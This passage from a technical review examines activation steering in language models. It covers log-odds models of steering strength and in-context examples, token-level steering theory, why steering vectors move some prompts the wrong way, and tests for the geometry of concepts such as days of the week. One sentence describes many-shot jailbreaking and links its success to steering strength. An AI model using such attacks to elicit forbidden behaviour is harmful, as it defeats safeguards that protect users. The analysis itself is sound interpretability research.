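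Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain a model's behaviour by its belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. Here a belief is a single probability, not a distribution over many hidden states. Suppose the layers after the steered one read this probability from the activation h with a fixed linear probe, so that its log-odds are w·h + c. Adding m times the steering vector v gives

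w·(h + m v) + c = (w·h + c) + m (w·v)

Each unit of strength adds the same amount, a = w·v, to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. If the probability starts at 10% and a is 1.1, the results are:

| Strength m | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 1 | −1.1 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 6 | 4.4 | 99% |

The algebra above works for any w and v, so it doesn't need Bigelow and colleagues' additional assumption that different features have nearly perpendicular directions. A good fit would therefore support a linear readout that is the same for every prompt, but would provide little evidence about the angles between features.

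Examples in the prompt can change the same probability. Suppose the prompt contains N questions, each with the answer a psychopath would give. By Bayes's rule, the evidence from these examples also adds to the log-odds. Language models gain less from each further example than an ideal Bayesian would, so the full formula gives N an exponent r below 1:

log-odds = b + a·m + k·N^r

Here b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and k sets the size of the examples' effect. To continue the example, let k = 0.55 and r = 0.5. Without steering, the persona's probability reaches 50% after 16 examples, because 0.55 × √16 = 2.2. One unit of steering towards the persona lowers this to 4 examples, and one unit against it raises it to 36. A small change in steering strength can therefore determine whether a long prompt changes the model's behaviour. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, an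 attack that fills the prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour.

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the model's prior belief and examples as evidence. The formula would be the same if steering also counted as evidence, so a good fit supports adding the effects of steering and examples but doesn't show that steering changes the prior.

### How well the formula fits

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. After 0 to 128 examples, the model read a statement and answered Yes or No to whether it would say it. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, k and r to probabilities averaged over 100 random prompts for each setting. They left some steering strengths out of the fit and predicted the results for those.

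| Model | Correlation of predicted and actual probabilities | Correlation for the number of examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |

The formula also predicted how a model learned swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was lower (0.87) for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

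These results don't follow from the softmax equation alone. The persona's answer was Yes to half the statements and No to the rest. A fixed vector added at the last layer would change the log-odds of Yes over No by the same amount for every statement, so it would make the persona's answer more likely on one half and less likely on the other. For steering to work on both halves, later layers must combine the persona with the statement, which requires a non-linear step.

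However, the high correlations are only a weak test of the curve's exact shape. Many of the held-out strengths were only 0.1 away from strengths used in the fit, and almost any S-shaped curve that shifts with strength would correlate well with probabilities that range from near 0 to near 1.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the fit covered strengths from −3 to 3 for the first three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At much larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer went to 50%, even after many examples. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers and had no clear effect in the small model phi-4-mini, and the formula doesn't predict any of these limits.

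### A curve built from token probabilities

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies a simplified setting in which concepts are separate groups of the tokens a model might produce. Every prompt belongs to one concept, and each token is more probable after prompts of its own concept. The model can assign any vector to any prompt and has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the mean vector for prompts of the target concept minus the mean vector for other prompts.

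Let g(z), the gain of token z, be the average of log P(z) over the target prompts minus its average over the other prompts. A logit is a log-probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, so steering with strength m adds m·g(z) to the logit of z, apart from another shared constant. The new probabilities are

P_m(z) ∝ P(z)·exp(m·g(z))

Suppose we steer a model with four tokens towards joy, and the tokens' gains are 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy", 0 for "table" and −1 for "sad".

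| Strength m | ecstatic | happy | table | sad | Both joy words | Log-odds of joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 60% | 30% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 1 | 7% | 24% | 58% | 11% | 31% | −0.80 |
| 2 | 29% | 36% | 32% | 2% | 65% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 62% | 28% | 9% | 0.2% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.02% | 98% | 4.05 |

As steering gets stronger, a token's probability rises as long as its gain is above the probability-weighted average gain. Steering also raises this average, so it passes the gains of more and more tokens, and their probabilities start to fall. The probability of "table" peaks at a strength of about 0.45 and that of "happy" at about 2.1, while that of "ecstatic" keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their setting, the probability of every token except those with the highest or lowest gain has a single peak. Tokens outside the target concept peak at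 lower strengths than those inside it, and the total probability of the target concept always rises.

They also calculate how much steering damages the model's predictions. For small m, the average loss on the training text rises by about

½ m² × (the variance of g over the possible next tokens, averaged over prompts)

Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. This variance is the squared Fisher length of the steering vector, so the result matches the formula for the KL divergence of a small step. The formula has no term proportional to the strength m because it assumes a perfectly trained model, whose loss is already as low as possible. In a real model, a small step in some directions could slightly improve predictions.

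### What happens at large strengths

Real transformers rescale their activations, which the simplified model leaves out. If someone adds a large enough multiple of the steering vector at every position, it becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The rescaling then removes its length but keeps its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the multiple grows, the logits approach a limit that depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt.

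This could explain why the persona's probability went to 50% in the earlier experiments. A model that gives the same answer to every statement will agree with the persona on half of them.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and sycophancy. As predicted, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and asked another model whether the concept was present. Most of the curves of concept frequency against steering strength were S-shaped, but sometimes the text filled with punctuation and the concept faded.

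The predicted peaks in token probabilities also appeared in a sample of tokens that were highly probable at a strength of 200. The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. When steering was at the last layer, the dominant tokens were the ones with the most extreme gains, but at intermediate layers they generally weren't.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that trait expression typically peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Neither the log-odds formula nor the token formula predicts this decline, so users need a separate way to find where the useful range ends.

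### A measurement that separates the two curves

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write a concept's probability with the tanh function, a logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to 1. Their curve therefore looks the same as the log-odds formula's, but the log-odds needn't rise in proportion to strength. In the token formula, they rise at a rate equal to the average gain of the concept's tokens minus the average gain of all other tokens, and both averages change with strength. In the joy example, successive units of strength add 1.40, 1.44, 1.61 and 1.80 to the log-odds, whereas the log-odds formula requires equal steps.

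A plot of probabilities would barely show the difference. A logistic curve that matches the joy example at strengths 0 and 3 is within about three percentage points of it at 1, 2 and 4. A better test would plot the log-odds of the concept against strength and check whether the line bends. The test also needs a concept that many words can express. With only two answers, such as Yes and No, the token formula also gives a straight line, so the persona experiments can't distinguish the theories.

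Changing the context also tests the log-odds formula. If the new context changes only b, the curve should shift left or right without changing shape. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared ordinary chat with an agent set-up, where the model had tools and worked over several turns. The strength that gave half the maximum effect rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent set-up for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell from 2,320 to 1,434 for Gemma-3-12B, whose activations require much larger steering strengths.

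In all five cases that Pinto analysed this way, shifting the curve sideways fitted better than stretching it vertically, but this fell to four when the analysis excluded the highest strengths. In three of the five, the size of the shift differed significantly between the lower and upper parts of the curve, so adding on the log-odds scale is a good approximation but not an exact law. Averaging could explain some of the discrepancy, because a more varied set of prompts gives a flatter average curve even if each prompt follows the formula.

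A comparison at a single strength can be misleading. In the same data, steering Llama-3.1-8B had 7% as much effect in the agent set-up as in chat at one strength, and 111% as much at another.

### When steering moves prompts the wrong way

According to the log-odds formula, steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, so for a given behaviour it should move all prompts in the intended direction or none. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering works unevenly across behaviours and prompts. Joschka Braun investigated the reasons in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 behaviours and Llama 2 7B Chat. On average, steering raised the log-odds of the intended answer, but it lowered them for about a third of the questions. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector that only favoured Yes over No would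 move half the questions the wrong way if each was the intended answer half the time.

The formula could still describe individual prompts if each had its own slope a. If the slopes were normally distributed, a third of them would be negative if their average was 0.43 standard deviations above zero, and 3% would be negative if it was 1.9 standard deviations above zero. Reliability would then depend on how much the slopes vary, which the average curve doesn't show.

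Braun found two geometric predictors of reliability. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of positive and negative examples. Discriminability is the distance between the positive and negative averages along that vector, divided by the typical spread within each group. For behaviours that scored higher on these measures, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

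For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which shortens the steering vector. These ratios imply length-weighted average cosines between the differences and the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively. Even in the best cases, a typical difference therefore points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector. Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too simple for many behaviours, because the required change varies from prompt to prompt.

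Bhattarai and Alhanai tested similar predictors on six models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They measured steerability as the slope of the average log-odds against steering strength, which corresponds to *a* in the log-odds formula. They computed the predictors from half of the examples and measured the slope on the other half.

| Predictor | Correlation with steerability, lowest to highest of six models |
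|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio: squared length of the steering vector divided by the variance within the two groups | 0.69–0.82 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 |
| Manifold capacity, which is higher if the groups stay separable after projection to fewer random dimensions | 0.47–0.76 |
| Estimated number of dimensions over which the individual differences vary | 0.16–0.39 |

Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio explained about 58% of the variation in steerability. Its correlation with steerability was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai adjusted for the dataset or the layer.

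Some of this correlation may come from the length of the steering vector. When the individual differences cancel, the vector is shorter, so adding it with the same multiplier moves the activation less. Giving all vectors the same length would remove this effect. Length alone doesn't explain why steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, so Braun's results on those questions are more informative.

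### Do the predictors reveal the cause?

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that steering fails when the difference of means misses the true direction of the concept. They built artificial activations from a known target direction and a random selection of other features. How closely the difference of means matched the target direction had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only −0.33 with the number of other features and −0.01 with how much their directions overlapped.

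In this artificial setting, more examples would average out the random features and correct the direction, but that doesn't seem to be enough for real behaviours. With 150 pairs of examples, most of Braun's vectors already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. If these vectors miss the right direction, most of the error must be systematic.

Braun also compared seven formats for the training prompts. Adding an instruction or worked examples made the differences from individual pairs agree much more closely, probably in part because every pair then contained the same extra text. But no format steered clearly better than the others, and steering still moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way. This suggests that low agreement is a sign that a behaviour is hard to steer rather than the cause. Vectors from different formats had cosines as low as 0.07 but tended to work well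 on the same behaviours. However, Braun tested every vector on questions in the same format, which may have favoured the vectors trained on it.

For some of the behaviours that were hard to steer, a linear classifier could separate the positive and negative activations with little or no overlap. This isn't evidence of a linear representation, because Braun measured the overlap on the 1,000 activations used to train the classifier. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

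### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from differences between prompts in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, but let the directions of independent concepts overlap, as some must when there are more concepts than dimensions.

Each prompt has its own axis for a given concept, which is the difference between the model's activations on the prompt with and without an instruction to express the concept. This axis is a sum of contributions from many concepts. For example, the axis (2, 0) could be the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another. The parts perpendicular to the axis, (0, 1) and (0, −1), cancel.

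A steering vector averaged over many prompts usually misses this axis. For example, (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) both point 14 degrees away from it. The first vector contains 1.25 parts of the target concept and 0.75 parts of the other, and the second contains the reverse. Two vectors equally close to the axis can therefore have different effects. In higher dimensions, Gao and colleagues summarise the deviations from the axis with a two-dimensional plane perpendicular to it, called the normal plane. The sensitive sectors are the ranges of directions in this plane that favour the target concept.

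According to the theory, one can infer how far a steering vector deviates from the axis but not whether it points into a sensitive sector. The size of the deviation can be calculated geometrically once the axis is known, although the proof includes every direction perpendicular to the axis, not just those in the plane. The sector depends on which concepts make up the axis, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, different combinations can produce the same axis. For example, the axis (2, 0) could equally be two parts of a third concept with direction (1, 0) and none of the target concept.

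This proof shows only that the axis and the steering vector are not enough to identify the sector. Anyone who can run the model can still predict whether a small step in any direction will raise or lower the target text's probability, by computing the gradient of that probability at the prompt's activation.

Gao and colleagues tested three predictions on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, using Gemma-2B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In the first test, they gradually removed the sideways part of each steering vector. Both the concept and garbled output then appeared only at higher steering strengths. But removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector would have both effects regardless of the geometry. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would separate the effect of geometry from that of length.

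To test the second prediction, they related steering success to the angle between the steering vector and the axis, using a formula with powers of the angle's sine and cosine. The best correlation rose to a single peak and then fell as they increased the sum of the two powers. This is weak support because they assumed the formula's form and searched for the powers that fit best.

In the third test, prompts with similar axes did not respond at similar strengths. The correlation was −0.03 at one layer of Gemma-2B and 0.02 at one layer of Qwen2.5-14B. The theory predicts this if the axis doesn't determine the sector, but noisy measurements of the strength at which a concept appears would also push the correlation towards zero.

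They also looked for the cylinder directly. For each prompt, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a target text, then ran PCA on the vectors. The first component explained 79% of the variance and the first three explained 95%. But every search started from a scaled copy of the prompt's axis, which made a single dominant direction likely. The loss varied by 6.05 along the first component and by 0.51 around the plane of the next two, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for random directions. The sectors may be real, but their effect was small on average, and the optimisation had selected these directions for their effect on the same loss.

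The evidence that steering effects differ between prompts is good, but the evidence for a cylinder is weak. A stronger test would be to map the sectors for one prompt and then predict which of two new vectors, equally long and equally far from the axis, steers that prompt better.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

If steering and examples add on the same scale, researchers can express the effect of one in units of the other. In the invented case above, one unit of steering replaces 12 of the 16 examples. Most comparisons instead report which method scores higher on a benchmark.

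Prompting beat steering in Shafran and colleagues' experiments with regions of activation space, but newer steering methods have narrowed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that learns to imitate a prompt's effect on activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. The method did better than existing steering methods, and it compared well with prompting on personas and on AxBench, which tests whether a method can bring a given concept into the model's answers. Prompting was still better on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows detailed instructions that a change along one direction can't fully represent.

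Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations* that comparisons with fine-tuning are rarer. Their literature review rates difference-of-means steering as reliable and prompting as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with Braun's experiments, where a third of questions moved the wrong way.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison on 11 tasks with few labelled examples. It compares fixed-strength steering and steering that adapts to the context with the fine-tuning methods LoRA and ReFT. All four methods can make only rank-1 changes, the simplest kind, at each token, so none should win just by being more flexible. With 50 test prompts per task, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only large differences on a single task would be informative.

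## How can rival theories be put to the same test?

Researchers have mostly tested each theory of activation geometry separately, on their own choice of model, layer and feature. A theory can pass such a test even if its rivals would pass it too, so a fair comparison needs a case where the theories predict different results.

Rival theories can be tested on the days of the week. If days are ordinary linear features, each has its own direction, roughly perpendicular to the other six. If text statistics determine the shape, the seven average activations lie roughly on a circle. The procedure proposed below combines precautions from several studies.

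### Five steps and the errors they prevent

Before looking at any activations, proponents of each theory should write down their predicted ratio of the Monday–Thursday distance to the Monday–Tuesday distance. If the days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the ratio is sin(3π/7)/sin(π/7), or about 2.25. If the seven directions are perpendicular and equally long, it is 1. Proponents of a theory based on text would have to calculate the ratio from word counts, since weaker waves on top of the circle reduce it. Without predictions made in advance, a researcher who measures 1.5 can present it as support for either theory.

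The numbers must also describe the same thing. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, two claims are directly comparable only if they allow the same changes of coordinates and concern the same kind of object.

The next step is a null baseline, the score a method reaches by chance. Shuffling the labels gives this baseline, but it doesn't rule out other explanations for a score above chance. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separates reasoning problems from factual questions, using 200 of each.

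| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direction in the activations | 99.75% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 48.75% |
| Length of the prompt | 64.75% |
| Vocabulary of the prompt | 96% |

The direction seems to reflect reasoning when it is compared with random labels, but when it is compared with the vocabulary score, it looks much more like a reflection of which words appear in mathematics problems. Each rival explanation therefore needs its own baseline. For the hierarchy of categories at the output layer, for example, the important baseline turned out to be random token vectors.

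The third step is to fit on some values and predict others. Suppose a researcher fits a linear map from activations to a circle using six of the days, then applies it to prompts about Thursday. If the model represents the days on a circle, Thursday should land between Wednesday and Friday. If every day has its own perpendicular direction, the other six days provide no information about Thursday's direction, and the map will put Thursday near the centre. Holding out only some prompts about each day would not separate the two theories, because a linear map can send seven perpendicular directions to any seven points, including points on a circle.

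An intervention then tests whether the model uses the structure, which a readout can't establish. Researchers should again state each theory's prediction in advance. For example, suppose they move an activation halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday. If the days lie on a circle, Tuesday and Wednesday should become the model's most likely outputs, but if the days have perpendicular directions, Monday and Thursday should still be the most likely.

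Finally, researchers should repeat the test on other training runs, in case the result is an accident of one run. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A probe still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but the difference-of-means directions before and after this training had an average cosine of only 0.453. The probe vectors had an average cosine of 0.445, but this is weaker evidence of change because many vectors can perfectly separate 400 examples in 1,024 dimensions. Even two probes for the same model could therefore point in different directions.

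Further training is also a less demanding test than retraining from a new random seed. Two separate runs may not share coordinates, so comparing their vectors directly is meaningless. A ratio of distances, such as the 2.25 above, is easier to compare.

### Seven days, 360 orders

Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders. This is 7! = 5,040 divided by 7, because the starting point doesn't matter, and then by 2, because the direction of travel doesn't either. A random order would therefore match the calendar with a probability of 1/360, or about 0.3%. Four seasons have only three possible orders, so a random order would match the calendar a third of the time. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders.

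The 0.3% applies to a researcher who checks one pair of principal components at one layer. Checking three pairs at each of 32 layers gives 96 chances of a match. If these were independent, at least one pair would match the calendar 23% of the time. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming the layer and components beforehand.

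A match on the first look is unlikely to be an accident. But it doesn't show that the points form a circle, because any seven points scattered around a centre have an order. It also doesn't show whether or how the model uses that order. GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the arithmetic. Even a model that gets the arithmetic right may not do it by turning around a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. That could still be compatible with the experiments in which moving an activation around the circle changed Llama's answer, because the circle might encode the day the question starts from while another mechanism does the sum.

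### A contest between seven shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to score different shapes on the same activations. For each candidate shape, the method does the following:

1. State how far apart any two values should be. For dates on a circle of radius 1, the distance is 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the gap between the dates as a fraction of a year, taking the shorter way round.
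2. Find points in at most three dimensions with these distances, as nearly as possible.
3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to those points.
4. Apply W to activations left out of the fit, and compare the distances between them with the ideal distances d_ij.

The last step gives a score called stress:

S = Σ (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

A perfect fit has a stress of 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, where S is the stress, so a higher score means a better fit. Their seven candidate geometries were a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and clusters at equal distances from each other.

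Each prompt described three people and ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". Tiblias and colleagues took the activation from the end of the prompt and labelled it with the date, time or duration that belonged to the right answer. They compared the shapes using ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, and then 500 resampled versions of the data. The best shape was largely the same across models from three families, and across Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. But it changed with the question, as the same dates formed a circle when the model had to say who came first and clusters when it had to say who did something in spring.

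This table gives the score of the best shape with real labels, then with shuffled ones.

| What the question is about | Best shape | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of dates | Circle | 1.93 / 1.00 | 2.93 / 0.86 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 5.51 / 1.00 | 8.16 / 0.96 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 3.00 / 0.51 | 2.60 / 0.52 |
| Historical events | Semicircle | 1.97 / 0.72 | 1.54 / 0.74 |
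| How often something happens | Logarithmic line | 3.41 / 0.52 | 3.65 / 0.50 |
| Times of day | Circle | 1.21 / 0.99 | 1.04 / 0.98 |

For times of day, the real labels scored barely better than the shuffled ones, yet the circle was significantly better than every other shape in the resampled data. This is probably because shapes score differently even when there is no real pattern. A bell-shaped cloud of points unrelated to the labels, scaled to fit as well as possible, scores about 1.0 for a circle and 0.55 for a straight line. In the resampled data, Qwen scored 1.13 and 0.56. A circle can therefore score best on activations with almost no structure. Tiblias and colleagues did find a clear circle earlier in the prompt, at the token for the time itself. They ran the shuffled test only for the best-scoring shape. It would be fairer to run it for all seven shapes and rank them by how much their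 scores improve on the shuffled ones.

The seasons have the opposite problem, because nearly every shape fits them. In Llama-3.1-8B, six of the seven shapes scored between 6.0 and 6.4. The four groups are so well separated that a linear map can arrange them on a line or a circle almost as easily as at equal distances from one another. When the question had only two labels, warm and cold, six shapes got exactly the same score, because two values have only one distance between them.

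Shuffling the labels also doesn't test shape, because it breaks the link between prompts and values completely. A drop in the score shows only that the activations contain information about the value. A test of shape would keep the prompts for each value together and shuffle the values, for example by giving every "daily" prompt the label for "yearly". If each frequency had its own direction, a logarithmic line would fit the scrambled values as well as the real ones. This test wouldn't help with clusters, where all the distances are equal. Tiblias and colleagues also note that their labels were spaced roughly logarithmically, which casts further doubt on the logarithmic lines.

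They also added random noise to the activations in the first layer, at the last token of the date or time. Noise in the subspace they had found reduced accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently needs the information in that subspace. But noise would also destroy a line or a set of clusters in the same subspace, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needs a circle.

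### What a significance test of linearity establishes

Lee and colleagues describe two 2025 studies that turned the linear representation hypothesis into a formal statistical test. Reizinger and colleagues took yes-or-no attributes that people had assigned to images, such as the size or position of the object. They tested whether a linear decoder could predict these attributes better than chance from the second-to-last layer of two image models. Guo and colleagues paired embeddings with their true attributes, such as gender, age and occupation, then paired the same embeddings with attributes at random. The true pairs had a stronger linear relationship, and the effects of separate attributes added up better for new combinations.

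Rejecting the null hypothesis in such a test means the labels and the activations are related. It doesn't mean the relation is linear, since a linear decoder can succeed on a curve too. The relation can also be very weak, because with 10,000 images divided equally between yes and no, 51% accuracy is enough to reject chance at the usual 5% level.

Lee and colleagues add that the null hypothesis has to specify what activations would look like without linear representations, which nobody knows. If the null is a multivariate normal distribution, rejecting it rules out little beyond that distribution. Failing to reject it wouldn't refute linearity, because the sample might be too small. Guo and colleagues' additive test is more informative than showing that a decoder beats chance, because a concept that combines non-additively with others could fail the additive test.

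### Swapping one variable between two runs

Causal abstraction is a stricter test of use. It requires that changing a variable in an algorithm have the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a circuit that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the answer is 1 if B₁ equals B₂.

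| Run | Inputs | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base, with B₁ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both ordinary runs give 1, but the algorithm predicts 0 after the swap. To test a network, researchers copy the activations corresponding to B₁ from the source run into the base run and check whether the output becomes 0. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the algorithm's prediction is right. In Geiger and colleagues' example network, B₁ corresponds to two hidden units that are equal exactly when the first two inputs match.

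In a language model, nobody knows beforehand which part of an activation corresponds to a variable. DAS, the method that did best in the earlier comparison with SAEs and regions, learns a rotation of the activation and treats a few of the new coordinates as the variable. It chooses the rotation for which swapping those coordinates between inputs best produces the predicted outputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under swaps doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

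Sutter and colleagues use this freedom to choose the map to prove that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. Their main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that every input produces a different activation at each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A flexible map can then identify which inputs produced the two activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and pick an activation that produces that answer, so the map itself does the calculation.

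Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even with networks that can't solve the task. The task was to choose which of two people receives something in a sentence ending with, for example, "Kristi gave it to". With a nonlinear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy under swaps.

One reply is that a good map must also work on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from training, accuracy was low, so the maps had partly memorised the names. Their theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that it will generalise. Geiger and colleagues likewise recommend linking the choice of allowed maps to generalisation and prediction.

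Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were almost perfect from the start. But this restriction can't settle a dispute between a linear theory and a nonlinear one. Sutter and colleagues advise choosing the kind of map based on whether there is reason to expect a linear representation.

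Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a coordinate g that records gender (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") but affects nothing. Suppose another coordinate, n, determines the verb, giving "is" below zero and "are" above it. The activation for "The man next to the counter" is (g, n) = (−1, −1).

A linear map can describe the same activation with the coordinates u = g = −1 and v = n − g = 0. If we replace u with +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep v = 0, the activation becomes (1, 1) in the original coordinates, so the model writes "are". Gender then seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses gender for this. Using linear maps, the paper found such false features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

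An ordinary run shows that the feature in the invented example is false, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A false feature for something the model does correctly would be harder to catch. One possible check is to compare the swap with the natural difference between the two kinds of sentence. Here the natural difference is (2, 0), but the swap moves the activation by (2, 2). This check is a proposal, and it wouldn't settle every case. In response to a similar objection, Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that using directions the model normally ignores doesn't necessarily make an intervention wrong.

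### Making a curve pay for its freedom

A curve can fit more sets of points than a straight line can, so we should prefer the curve only if it better predicts data that were not used in the fit.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, show how to keep such an account. They gave six language and vision-language models the same texts or images with two different instructions, such as naming the topic of a story or its emotion. They then looked for one map that turned the activations for the first instruction into those for the second. They tried five kinds of map, each of which includes the one before it as a special case:

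1. a shift
2. a shift with a rotation or reflection and uniform scaling
3. the same, but with a separate scale for each axis
4. any affine map
5. a small neural network

In a 4,096-dimensional space, a shift has 4,096 adjustable numbers and an affine map has nearly 17 million. Each kind of map is credited only with the additional variance it explains on new texts or images, compared with the next simpler kind. This credit can be negative if the more flexible map overfits. The shift explained the most variance, the affine map added the next largest share, and the neural network added little.

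Cheng and Kriegeskorte then replaced the activation at one layer with its mapped version and ran the rest of the model. The shift alone moved the answers towards the second instruction, and the more flexible maps brought them closer still. The maps can therefore rank differently on explained variance and on behaviour, which is a reason to report both.

Curves could be compared in the same way. The test proposed earlier could be used to fit a line, a circular arc and a free spline to every second age, then compare how well each predicts the activations and answers for the ages left out. Repeating the fits on a network with random weights would show how much of their success comes from the fitting method.

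A test should penalize a curve according to how much of it was fitted to the activations. Karkada and colleagues derived curves from word counts, so the shape was fixed before anyone looked at the model's activations. In that respect, these curves have less freedom than a straight line whose direction comes from the activations.

### Where the theories disagree

One experiment already distinguishes belief-state geometry from a theory based only on pair counts. In Shai and colleagues' process, two random bits are followed by a third that depends on both, but any two of the three bits are independent. Pair counts therefore match what chance would predict and contain no structure from which to predict a geometry. The transformer's activations still reflected the ideal beliefs. This favours belief-state geometry for that artificial source, but ordinary text has many informative pair counts.

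Superposition and text statistics also lead to different predictions about topics that often appear together. In the toy networks, features that always occurred together became perpendicular when there were enough dimensions, which kept them from interfering. In the theory of word vectors, words that occur together more often than chance have positive dot products, so they point in partly the same direction. A proposed experiment would train small transformers on artificial text about several topics and vary how often two of the topics share a document. As they share documents more often, the cosine between their directions should stay near zero if superposition is right and rise if the text-statistics theory is right.

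In the table, every experiment is a proposal except the one marked as done.

| Theory | Quantity it predicts | Layer it covers | Baseline it must beat | Experiment that separates it from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal linear representation hypothesis | Change in the log-odds of word pairs; angles between concepts | Last layer | Nonsense categories and shuffled token vectors, tested on new words | Against information geometry: does one fixed vector per concept disturb whole responses as little as a vector recomputed for each prompt? |
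| Information geometry | KL divergence that a given step causes | Last layer; inner layers for small steps | Euclidean steps and differences of means with the same effect on the concept | Against belief-state geometry: if two prompts have the same next-token probabilities but different continuations, does swapping their activations change the later text? |
| Superposition | Interference between features, given how many are present | Any layer in principle | Random dictionaries and models with random weights | Against text statistics: do the directions of two topics move together as the topics co-occur more often? |
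| Text statistics | Positions of related words, calculated from word counts | Word vectors; the extension to inner layers is empirical | Shuffled values and similarities in spelling | Against separate linear features: is Monday about twice as far from Thursday as from Tuesday, or equally far? |
| Belief-state geometry | Distances between contexts, calculated from the probabilities of hidden states | Residual stream, with no particular layer specified | Untrained networks and probes on recent tokens | Against text statistics: do activations reflect beliefs when all pair counts match chance? (Done for the three-bit process; proposed for natural-looking text) |
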